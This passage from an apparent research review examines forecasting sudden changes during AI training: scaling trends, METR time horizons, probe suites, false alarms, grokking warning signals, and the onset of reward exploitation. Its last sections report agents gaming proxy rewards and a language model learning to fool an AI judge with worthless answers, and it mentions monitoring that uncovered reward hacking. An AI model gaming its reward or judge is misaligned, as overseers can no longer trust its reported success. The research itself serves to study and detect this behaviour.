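Results from small models can also mislead if researchers don't search hard enough for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that a smooth law for the loss holds down to 4 million parameters, but only with a thorough search. With four settings tried at each size, no law was visible, and it took 256 to estimate one accurately. Good settings were also rarer in small models. About 8 per cent of random settings came close to the best result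 at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. Too little search will therefore make small models look worse than they need be, which could exaggerate the gain from size. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks follow a reliable trend with size.

Another forecasting problem with a clear yes-or-no answer is whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that predicts this from smaller models or from early checkpoints of the same run, and so extrapolates over both model size and training time. The researchers argued that failing to predict memorisation is worse than a false alarm, because the developer then pays for a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap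 trial.

### A smooth trend in task length

The best-known forecast at the frontier uses task length instead of loss. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks the time horizon of the strongest models, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

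A smooth trend like this implies that the success rate on tasks of any one length changes quickly. If the pass-mark formula holds with hours of work in place of steps, a model with a horizon of *H* hours completes a *T*-hour task with probability 0.5^(*T*/*H*). The table shows this probability for a 32-hour task, starting from a horizon of eight hours.

| Months from the start | Horizon in hours | Success on a 32-hour task |
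| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 6% |
| 3.6 | 16 | 25% |
| 7.2 | 32 | 50% |
| 10.8 | 64 | 71% |
| 14.4 | 128 | 84% |

The model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding in a little over a year, while the horizon just keeps doubling. The trend is more useful than a loss curve for predicting when this will happen, because someone who knows how long a task takes a person can use it to estimate a rough date.

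The date in the table, however, is for an average task of that length. The model may always complete some 32-hour tasks and never complete others, as GPT-4o seemed to do on customer-service tasks. A particular task may therefore become feasible long before that date or remain impossible long after it. The horizon could keep doubling smoothly even if individual tasks suddenly went from impossible to reliable.

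The trend also covers only the kinds of work on METR's list, and the measured horizon depends most on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know when models will be able to find a type of security flaw. The trend gives a reasonable prior for flaws that take an expert 30 hours to find, provided finding them resembles METR's software tasks. If finding them depends on one skill that models lack, the evaluator needs to measure that skill separately.

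## Testing many separate skills at every checkpoint

Researchers can measure skills separately with a probe suite, a set of tests that they run on every checkpoint. They plot one curve per test instead of averaging the results. The tests have to stay the same, or a change in a curve could come from a test instead of the model. Some tests measure behaviour, such as the share of sums a model gets right. Others check for information inside the network that may not yet affect its behaviour.

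### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They wanted to know when its network began to represent ideas that human players use. They defined each concept as a formula that turns a chess position into a number, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the team wrote 116 more.

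AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. For each concept, block and checkpoint, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicted the concept's value, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They scored the predictions on 30,000 other positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They used the same positions and fitting method for every checkpoint, so a rising score had to come from a change in the network. They also tried to predict each concept directly from the board, to identify the concepts that need no computation by the network.

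Stockfish's overall judgement of a position was hard to predict before step 16,000. By step 64,000, the prediction score was above 0.75 after ten blocks, and it levelled off at about step 128,000. Scores for many other concepts began to rise around step 32,000, about when the network's choice of moves changed. For 25,000 steps, the network spread its preferences almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves. Within the next 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the run, it adopted a standard opening, moving the king's pawn two squares.

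Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also looked at 100 games between each of three pairs of checkpoints and described the differences in play before seeing any of the measurements. The table compares his descriptions with the rating gaps between checkpoints. The team estimated those gaps separately, using games that began with selected openings.

| Steps | Measurements of the network | Kramnik's description of the later player | Elo gain |
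| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | The number and value of pieces start to influence its estimate of who is winning | Understands what pieces are worth | Not given |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to matter, and standard openings settle | Judges king safety better in unbalanced positions | 343 to 365 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Piece values approach those in chess textbooks | Knows which attacks will succeed | 123 to 152 |

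The rating rose by about 11 points per 1,000 steps in the middle period and about 2 in the last one, so it reflected a burst of learning. But a gain of 350 points could have come from better openings, better king safety or both. Kramnik suspected that tactical skill came before long-term planning, so the team played separate matches from tactical and quiet openings. The Elo gains in the two sets of matches differed by less than 30 points, so even separate ratings revealed little about what the program had learned.

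A second training run produced very similar concept curves, but the openings were less consistent. In reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs settled on a knight move about 90 per cent of the time, and the other two chose a pawn move almost as often. An earlier run would therefore have helped predict when chess concepts would appear, but not which of two good defences the program would prefer. McGrath and colleagues also expect the openings to appear at a different training step if the self-play games switch to the newest network more or less often.

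A high score shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, or the probe may have found something correlated with the concept. A low score can mean that the penalty hid a concept spread over many activations, or that the network rates the seriousness of a threat differently from Stockfish. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to predict from an early block and much harder to predict from later ones, so probing only the last block would have missed them.

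### Skills that hide-and-seek agents did not carry over

Baker and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They wrote five tasks using the same kinds of boxes and ramps as hide-and-seek. For each task, they took the hide-and-seek network, reset its final layer and trained it on the task. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also repeated the tests with networks from each of the six stages of strategy.

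| Task | Result against the other two networks | Change over the six stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and count them | Slightly worse than the exploring network | Very good at stage 1, then lost |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better | Improved at every stage, by 20% in all |
| Find the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better | Improved overall |
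| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better | Little connection |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower | Little connection |

The last row is the most surprising. A network from stage 1, which had never used a tool, did about as well on the building tasks as later networks, even though the hiders had been building shelters since stage 2. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to transfer easily, and that the better results came from reusing more general features, such as memory.

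These tests would therefore have been a poor way to detect the start of tool use. The shelter curve showed nothing unusual when the hiders began to build forts. The counting test did show that the agents lost an ability while their strategies were becoming more sophisticated, which could not be seen in the reward.

### Held-out tasks in XLand

To track skills across XLand's many tasks, Stooke and colleagues (2021) set aside evaluation tasks that the agent never trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They put the scores on a common scale and reported percentiles instead of one average. An agent that scores 50 on every task and one that scores 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest both average 50, but their 25th-percentile scores are 50 and 0, respectively.

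Percentiles show how many tasks an agent fails but not which ones, so the team also wrote probe tasks by hand to examine particular kinds of behaviour. They found trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use and switching between goals, and saw cooperation emerge with training. The final agent scored some reward on every evaluation task that a person could solve. This is good evidence that its abilities were broad, but an agent could score some reward on a task long before it played that task well.

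### Language models and their saved checkpoints

Language models are easier to test this way because researchers can sort text into many narrow categories. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, grouped by the rule that the ungrammatical one breaks. At the start of training, the model generally assigns both sentences equal probability. The study tracks the difference in probability separately for each rule, so progress on one rule cannot hide a lasting failure on another.

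The checkpoints in that study run from steps 100, 350 and 1,250 up to 30,800, with larger gaps later. The paper explains that models change fast early in training and that saving every step would take too much storage. This schedule is sensible for grammar but would be bad for hide-and-seek, where box surfing appeared after 380 million games.

Several developers publish checkpoints for other researchers to test. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses four families of models with published checkpoints, and the checkpoints it tests can be far apart. In the first stage of OLMo 3, which lasts about 1.4 million steps, it tests a checkpoint at step 512,000 and the next at 1,024,000, so it could date a skill that appeared between them only to within about a third of the stage. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training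 Data, and Scale* (2025) released a suite for comparing runs, which covers three network designs with six seeds each and 73 checkpoints per seed, or 1,314 checkpoints in all.

Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid fixed categories by splitting the loss by direction. In their addition experiment, the average loss levelled off after about 1,000 of 10,000 steps. When they grouped examples by plain loss, no group had its main breakthrough after that point, but when they used the split loss, 36 per cent of the groups did.

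Noise can look like a late breakthrough, but when Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss along random directions, only 3 per cent of groups had one, so noise is unlikely to explain the 36 per cent. Scaling up is a bigger problem. The largest model in the study had 40 million parameters, and they warn that large models may not allow such frequent checkpoints, which would leave less signal for the grouping.

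### Late notice and false alarms

Researchers see a jump in a test score only after it has happened, and a fast change will usually be over before the next checkpoint. A slower change leaves some time to react. AlphaZero took about ten checkpoints to adopt the king's pawn opening, so someone tracking that move could have seen the trend early. The order in which skills appear can also give warning. AlphaZero learned what pieces are worth before it learned standard openings, so someone who knew this from an earlier run could have taken its learning of piece values as a hint that standard openings would follow.

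Developers can still return to an earlier checkpoint if they notice a change too late to prevent it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends setting an acceptable range for each measurement in advance. If a score leaves its range, developers return to the last good checkpoint and continue with different data or settings. According to the review, no published system carries out this whole procedure at scale.

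Running many tests also produces many false alarms. Suppose a team runs 200 tests on 100 checkpoints and investigates every change large enough to happen by chance only 1 per cent of the time. That makes about 20,000 comparisons, so the team should expect about 200 false alarms even if the model never changes. If ten real shifts occur and the tests catch all of them, only one alarm in 21 is real. Probing each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks separately would multiply the number of false alarms by 20.

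A fixed threshold in percentage points doesn't avoid the problem. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which three successive versions of a model correctly recommend urgent medical help 85, 90 and 20 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 10 points, only the second change counts as a shift. But if each test has 100 questions and the true rate stays at 85 per cent, chance will produce a change of at least 10 points about once in 20 comparisons, or roughly 1,000 false alarms in 20,000 comparisons. With 400 questions per test, there would be only one or two false alarms.

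The team could instead require stronger evidence for each alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at 5 per cent, it would need to ignore any change that luck could produce more than once in 400,000 comparisons. On a 100-question test with a score near 50 per cent, the score would then have to move by 33 points to raise an alarm, instead of 18, so the team would rarely detect gradual changes.

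Retesting takes less computation. The team reruns each flagged test with new questions on the two checkpoints involved. Of the 200 false alarms, about two will be flagged again by chance, and the reruns add 2 per cent to the amount of testing. The questions must be new because the old answers include the chance variation that triggered the alarm. However, the retest will miss a real shift only just large enough to trigger an alarm about half the time. A second training run gives a similar check, since noise rarely triggers an alarm on the same test at the same step in both runs.

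### Behaviours that nobody listed

The main objection to probe suites is that they test only for behaviours someone has thought of. In the hide-and-seek work, for example, box surfing surprised the team, and none of the five tasks measured it. Broad suites can still reveal some unexpected behaviours through errors in tests written for something else. McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's judgement of positions, then looked at where the prediction was furthest off. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network was apparently anticipating the capture, which Stockfish handles in its search.

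Open-ended review goes further, because a person or model compares checkpoints without a list of behaviours. Kramnik's review is encouraging, but it confirmed the suite without revealing anything missing from it, since material and king safety were already among the concepts the team was probing. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) is a better test of the objection. It used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted concepts from the network without human labels. It kept only the concepts that another AI could learn and that went beyond the patterns in human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples to see whether people could understand and use the concepts.

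Language models can now do some of this transcript reading. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), GPT-5 compared 30 pairs of transcripts, each pair showing a coding agent attempting the same task before and after reinforcement learning. It noted more use of tools in 73 per cent of pairs and a different way of solving the problem in 47 per cent. These notes agreed with the statistics the researchers had collected. But a sample this small can miss rare behaviour. If a new exploit appears in 2 per cent of the trained agent's transcripts, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 30 contains it.

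Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used two methods to look for changes over 25 batches of training in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory. In the first, a language model summarised each game and then each batch, and a stronger model proposed 14 ways in which behaviour had changed. In the second, another model read the transcripts, and a tool broke down its internal activity into about 262,000 features. The researchers picked out features that became stronger or weaker during training, and a language model grouped similar ones.

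To check the proposals, they gave AI judges one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A proposal passed if knowing it made the judges significantly more accurate.

| Source of the proposals | Passed |
| --- | --- |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 |

The successful proposals included asking questions to gather intelligence and switching languages mid-conversation. The analysis also found reward hacking that surprised the researchers, so the objection does not apply to every kind of monitoring. The proposals from summaries did badly even though Diplomacy experts had rated them highly, which suggests that a plausible description of a change is weak evidence that it happened. However, the check may have been unfair to them because each excerpt had only 250 tokens, while a full game has about 50,000, so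 a true claim about a long-running deception could easily fail.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it draws orange cats when asked for cats in a kitchen. With existing methods, 40 to 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false on average.

They then used half of the queries to search for patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. From the test results, they gave each pattern an evidence score, roughly like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. With 20 candidates and a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, a single pattern needs a score of 200, but five can pass together if each scores at least 40. This reduced the share of false discoveries to about the target but also removed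 36 per cent of the true ones. A newer version of the method recovers more true discoveries because researchers don't have to decide in advance how many patterns to test.

Madras and colleagues studied one model at a time, but the same split would work for comparing two checkpoints. Once a review has confirmed a new behaviour, researchers can write a test for it and run it on older checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. Blount's group used frozen bacteria in the same way to date the onset of citrate use.

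## Warning signals before sudden generalisation in small networks

Tests of separate skills usually detect a jump only after it has happened. A warning requires a precursor signal, a measurable quantity that changes before the new behaviour becomes visible. The lead time is the number of steps between the signal and the onset of the behaviour. The idea that such signals should exist comes largely from the theory of tipping points, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought to wide attention in a 2009 review of sudden changes in ecosystems, climate and other systems. The theory also explains why some sudden changes come without warning.

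### Two ways to leave a stable state

Suppose a system sits near a resting point. Random shocks push it away, and at each step it recovers a fraction *k* of the distance. If *x* is its distance from the resting point, then

*x* (next) = (1 − *k*) × *x* + shock

Over many steps, the variance of *x* settles at σ² / (*k*(2 − *k*)), where σ is the typical size of a shock, and the correlation between successive values is 1 − *k*. If slowly changing conditions push *k* towards zero, the resting point loses stability, recovery slows, and both the variance and the correlation rise before the system tips. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

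| Share recovered per step | Steps to recover half the distance | Variance (σ = 1) | Correlation between successive values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

A monitor can still miss the warning if it measures the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable movement in other directions can mask the rise in variance and correlation. Suppose a monitor records the sum of one quantity that is losing stability and many independent ones whose combined variance stays at 50. When *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance of the failing quantity quadruples, but the total rises by only 8 per cent. Real data pose further problems. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites work that found such signals to be of limited use for lakes.

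A system can also leave a resting point that is as stable as ever. A ball in a valley may receive an unusually large run of kicks that carries it over a ridge into a deeper valley. The average wait is roughly

τ = τ₀ × *e* raised to the power Δ*E*/*T*

where Δ*E* is the height of the ridge, *T* the strength of the noise and τ₀ a constant that sets the timescale. If the ridge is five times the noise, the wait is 148 τ₀, and halving the noise lengthens it to about 22,000 τ₀. The valley keeps its shape throughout, so *k*, the variance and the correlation do not drift upwards as the jump approaches. As with the rare mutations that end a plateau in evolutionary search, the chance of a jump in the next 1,000 steps does not depend on how long the wait has already been.

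### Grokking as a test bed

Most experiments on warning signals in neural networks use grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is high. In the standard example, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained small networks on a fifth of the 9,409 possible sums. The networks got all the training sums right within about 500 steps. Their accuracy on the other sums stayed near chance for thousands more steps, then jumped to 100 per cent, at step 14,360 on average over ten runs.

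Researchers can repeat this easily, since a run takes about five minutes on one graphics card and they know roughly when the jump will come. The training curve does not help predict the jump. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may generalise soon or never. Whether it generalises depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step.

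### An alarm based on the order of updates

Xu's signal measures how much the order of two training updates matters. The program updates the network on batch A and then batch B, returns to the starting parameters, and updates it on B and then A. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates. On a sphere, unlike on a plane, walking east and then north leads to a different place from walking north and then east. A large defect likewise means that the loss surface around the network is strongly curved. The signal gives a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

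One of Xu's tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained 13 networks at five learning rates, which set the size of each update. Twelve networks grokked, 11 of them after the alarm and one without any alarm. The lead time was 44 to 97 per cent of the steps before grokking in individual runs, or 53 to 97 per cent when averaged by learning rate.

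These percentages depend more on the length of the runs than on the alarm. The alarm went off between steps 700 and 3,000 in all 11 runs, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. At one learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500 in two runs, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In another of Xu's tasks, tracking the depth of nested brackets, runs with later alarms grokked earlier at one learning rate. Alarms at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 were followed by grokking at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

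Xu nevertheless fitted a law to the SCAN runs, with *t* as the grokking step:

lead time = 0.149 × *t*¹·¹⁸

The high R² (0.990) is unsurprising, because the lead time is *t* minus a fairly small number. At *t* = 115,000 the law gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm some 25,000 steps before training began. The measured lead was 112,000. Any law with an exponent above 1 eventually puts the alarm before the start of training, and this one does so for runs that grok after about step 39,000. A forecaster would also have to solve the law for *t*, which is the unknown, and an alarm at step 1,500 gives two solutions, near steps 4,700 and 29,000.

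The defect has some connection with the cause of grokking. Adding noise that raised it made SCAN networks grok about 32 per cent sooner, though a single large perturbation stopped them from grokking within the training budget. Suppressing updates outside the network's main directions of movement delayed or prevented grokking on every task. The defect is therefore evidence about whether a jump can happen, but it predicts the timing poorly.

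### A forecast of the remaining time

Truong and colleagues tried to forecast the date itself. They recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer on 512 fixed examples and measured how evenly its variation was spread over the available directions. Their measure, normalised spectral entropy, is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. With four directions that hold 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the variation, it would be 0.12. During training it fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61, the average value at the moment of grokking. The fitted forecast is

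steps remaining = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)¹·⁶⁵

An entropy of 0.75 therefore means about 9,700 more steps, and 0.65 means about 1,300.

The formula explained 54 per cent of the variation in remaining time (R² = 0.543). When the researchers fitted it to nine runs and applied it to the tenth, the error first fell below 20 per cent an average of about 12,000 steps before grokking. The typical range of error for a single run was about 6,000 steps either way.

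A warning of 12,000 steps in a run of about 14,000 has to come near the start, when the network has barely finished memorising. Always predicting step 14,360, without using the entropy, would be within 20 per cent from the first step for every run that grokked between about steps 12,000 and 18,000. Nobody can tell during a run when the error drops below 20 per cent, because that requires knowing when the network will grok. The researchers also report a final error of 3 to 4 per cent, but they measured it one step before grokking, when predicting that the network was about to grok would have been almost exactly right.

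The entropy gap was compared with six other predictors, including the overall size of the parameters, which explained only 7 per cent. The comparison left out the number of steps already taken, which is the obvious alternative since the remaining time falls by exactly one with every step.

A drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps gives a shorter but more concrete warning. It came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, it came before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the shorter runs, which left little room for the 1,000-step window.

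### A signal taken from tipping-point theory

The most direct use of the theory is in Yang (2026), *Feature Lottery?*. Yang fits a set of clusters to a network's hidden activity, without influencing the network. At first all the cluster centres sit at the same point. They stay there as long as each cluster is wide enough to cover the data, and split apart once the clusters become narrower than the data's widest spread. If β is the tightness of the clusters (one divided by their variance) and β_c is one divided by the variance of the activity in its widest direction, the distance ε between the centres changes at the rate

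(β − β_c) × ε − α × ε³ + noise

where α is a positive constant. Below β_c, any small separation shrinks at the rate β_c − β, which plays the part of *k* in the earlier formula. Above it, the separation grows. The ratio β/β_c therefore shows how close the collapsed state is to tipping, and computing it takes no labelled examples.

Yang tested it on an image model. After two normal epochs (passes through the training data), one copy continued unchanged and another continued with much smaller batches. Twenty-five batches later, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.48 in the normal copy and 6.98 in the other. Their training losses, 6.809 and 6.869, differed by no more than the usual noise. In longer runs from scratch with two altered recipes, the ratio diverged from that of a normal run at epoch 2, and accuracy diverged at epoch 10. One recipe ended up worse than normal and the other better.

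Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds after seeing the results, so it is unclear how much the ratio would differ between two normal runs. The ratio was also reacting to a change Yang had just made. Detecting such a change helps to spot a faulty set-up, but it is easier than forecasting a change that arises by itself.

### Signals without a jump

A precursor is useful only if it rarely appears when no jump follows, and all three signals do badly on this test. In an earlier paper by Xu, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks grokked four arithmetic operations but never generalised on two others. The defect eventually rose to at least 513 times its starting level in the runs that grokked and to at most 47 times in the runs that did not. This gap is clear only in hindsight, because the curves overlapped early in training. A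 rise of 30 to 50 times is also well above the alarm's tenfold threshold, so runs that never generalise can trigger it. A stricter threshold would separate the groups but give a later warning.

The SCAN paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. That is different from counting false alarms, which are alarms with no jump after them. Xu's list of SCAN runs also omits the thirteenth run, which never grokked.

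Truong and colleagues themselves report a false alarm for entropy. They trained a simpler network, without the attention mechanism that language models use, to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it was still failing on unseen sums after 80,000 steps.

Yang's ratio passed its critical value between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs of the grokking experiment. Three of those runs had no weight decay and never grokked, yet they ended with the highest ratios. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will grok, but nearly all of the predictive power comes from the weight decay. Networks grokked after about 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 and after about 147,000 at 0.1. A power law in weight decay came within about a quarter of the measured average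 at each of six settings. The power law does forecast when a network will grok, but it relies on a setting the designer chose and on earlier runs of the same task.

### Whether grokking is a tipping point at all

If grokking is a jump over a barrier, searching for a precursor may be hopeless. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) argue that it is such a jump in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They started a linear network with 170 parameters in a state where it had learned only one of two features. The network learned both in about 10 epochs from a random start, but from that state it took about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. The noise that drives the escape comes from training on random batches, and its strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When they varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape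 time closely followed the formula for escape over a barrier (R² = 0.991).

This is strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about grokking in general, because Yang's networks grokked while training on the whole training set at every step, with no batch noise to push them over a ridge. Yang also found that a barrier-type formula underestimated the longest waits by a factor of about 1.7 and fitted worse than the power law. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) likewise concludes that noise alone is not enough, and that generalisation needs an optimiser that channels the noise in particular directions.

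Other results suggest that networks approach grokking gradually, rather than being pushed into it by a chance fluctuation. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tracked the overall size of a network's parameters. The size rises during memorisation and then shrinks under weight decay, and on a given task grokking came at nearly the same size each time. Changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the size at grokking by less than 1 per cent. Someone who knew that size from earlier runs could presumably extrapolate the decline to predict when grokking would occur. But the size is not a threshold that triggers grokking, since networks held at a fixed size grokked at whatever value the researchers chose, and a value 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the wait.

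A network may also be making progress before its accuracy improves. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how cleanly a network's internal activity separates the different answers by finding the smallest number of random dimensions needed to tell them apart. This number fell gradually from early in training. Depending on the task and network, about 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent of the fall on unseen examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. In their account, the final layer fits the training examples quickly, but accuracy on new ones improves only once the slower internal changes catch up.

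As with the pass mark on a 20-step task, forecasters can extrapolate from the gradual change, which they could not do with a barrier. But a smooth decline has no particular point at which to raise an alarm, and Chou and colleagues do not give a value at which accuracy will rise sharply.

They also found that one well-known example, in which networks appeared to grok on handwritten digits, was an artefact of the training setup. The networks had starting weights more than four times the usual size and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Internal separation got worse during the early epochs, and final accuracy was about 80 per cent on a task where a much older method reaches nearly 98 per cent. The delay disappeared with ordinary settings.

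### Larger models

Xu's networks had between 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters, and Xu has not tested whether the defect behaves the same way in language models with billions of parameters. Truong and colleagues used one-layer networks and leave tests on models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters to future work. Their threshold was about 0.6 on arithmetic but 0.655 on permutations, so it would need calibrating for each new task, which requires having seen the jump before. The link between parameter size and timing weakened when Truong, Doan and colleagues added a normalisation layer, a standard part of language models.

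Yang also tested a language model with 160 million parameters. Its hidden activity varied mostly along a few directions, so much so that the clusters started out past the critical point and there was no crossing to observe. Yang therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and tested whether its early state predicted which features would become interpretable. Each feature's score was the share of its strongest responses that belonged to one part of speech, such as nouns. The top tenth of features at step 1,000 of 20,000 ended with an average score of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. Unlike the grokking signals, this method forecasts which features will become interpretable. However, the language model's parameters stayed fixed, so the forecast is about how the autoencoder develops, not the language model.

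The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. Xu takes five measurements every 100 to 500 steps. Each needs four passes, compared with one for an ordinary training step, so together they add between 4 and 20 per cent to the computation. Measuring spectral entropy adds less than 1 per cent.

A harder problem is that a large model learns many skills at different times, but the defect is a single number for the whole network. A change that precedes one rare skill might not show up in that number, just as the failing quantity did not show up in the sum with a steady variance of 50. Measuring the defect only on examples of one skill might avoid this, but someone would have to choose the skill before it appears.

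## Forecasting when reward exploits take over

Exploits suit forecasting experiments because researchers can plant a loophole, which tells them what to watch for and lets them compare the proxy reward with the outcome they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing from the true reward in a known way, such as giving one goal too little weight or covering only part of a road network. They trained agents on the proxy rewards and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward.

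The agents differed in capability, mainly through network size, which varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Training on five of the nine proxies produced agents with low true reward. For four of those five, proxy reward rose quickly and true reward fell sharply at a threshold network size.

In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car was stuck.

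Extrapolating the true reward from the smaller networks would have missed this. Exploitation also occurred in tasks where the two rewards were positively correlated, so an early rise in both did not rule out exploitation later. Since the thresholds come mostly from comparing trained agents of different sizes, they don't show when exploitation begins within a training run.

Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare an unknown agent with a small agent that people had checked, measuring how far their choices differ in the same situations. A detector succeeds when it gives a problematic agent a larger distance than an acceptable one, which guessing would do half the time. One distance measure succeeded 89 per cent of the time on a traffic task and 45 per cent on the COVID task. Another succeeded 88 per cent of the time on COVID and 57 per cent on a different traffic task. Each task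 had only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough. The detectors also work only once a problematic agent exists, so they cannot forecast one.

### Which loophole comes first

Three experiments from 2026 tried to forecast exploitation itself. In the most recent, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be right. The researchers listed 14 patterns of worthless answer and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.

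A judge's weakness matters in training only if the model produces answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combined the two rates in a number they call exposure:

exposure = 256 × (share of the model's answers that follow the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

The model writes 256 answers per training step, so exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training. The table shows one of the paper's runs, in which two patterns competed.

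| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the starting model's answers | 2.58% | 0.56% |
| Share the judge accepts | 69% | 86% |
| Answers per step | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Exposure (accepted answers per step) | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The judge is easier to fool with B, but the model would collect rewards for A almost four times as often. Lyu and colleagues also fitted a rule for timing to their earlier runs, which is roughly

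onset = 281 / exposure¹·⁰³

This roughly means that a pattern takes over once it has earned a fixed number of rewards. For A, the forecast onset is step 59, with a 90 per cent window from step 32 to step 111. The researchers checked 200 answers every ten steps and set the onset when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. A's measured onset was step 40.

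In the main experiment, 12 of 36 runs led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure took over first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one the model produced most often in only two. The 12 runs started from three versions of the model, so they are not independent tests. The judge's error rate alone predicted whether the model would exploit a given pattern at all nearly as well as exposure did.

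The follow-up runs are stronger evidence because the researchers recorded their forecasts before training. In six runs, including the one above, they chose two patterns so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different forecasts. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to take over and the window for its onset every time, and the onset always came in the first half of the window. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to take over in three of them.

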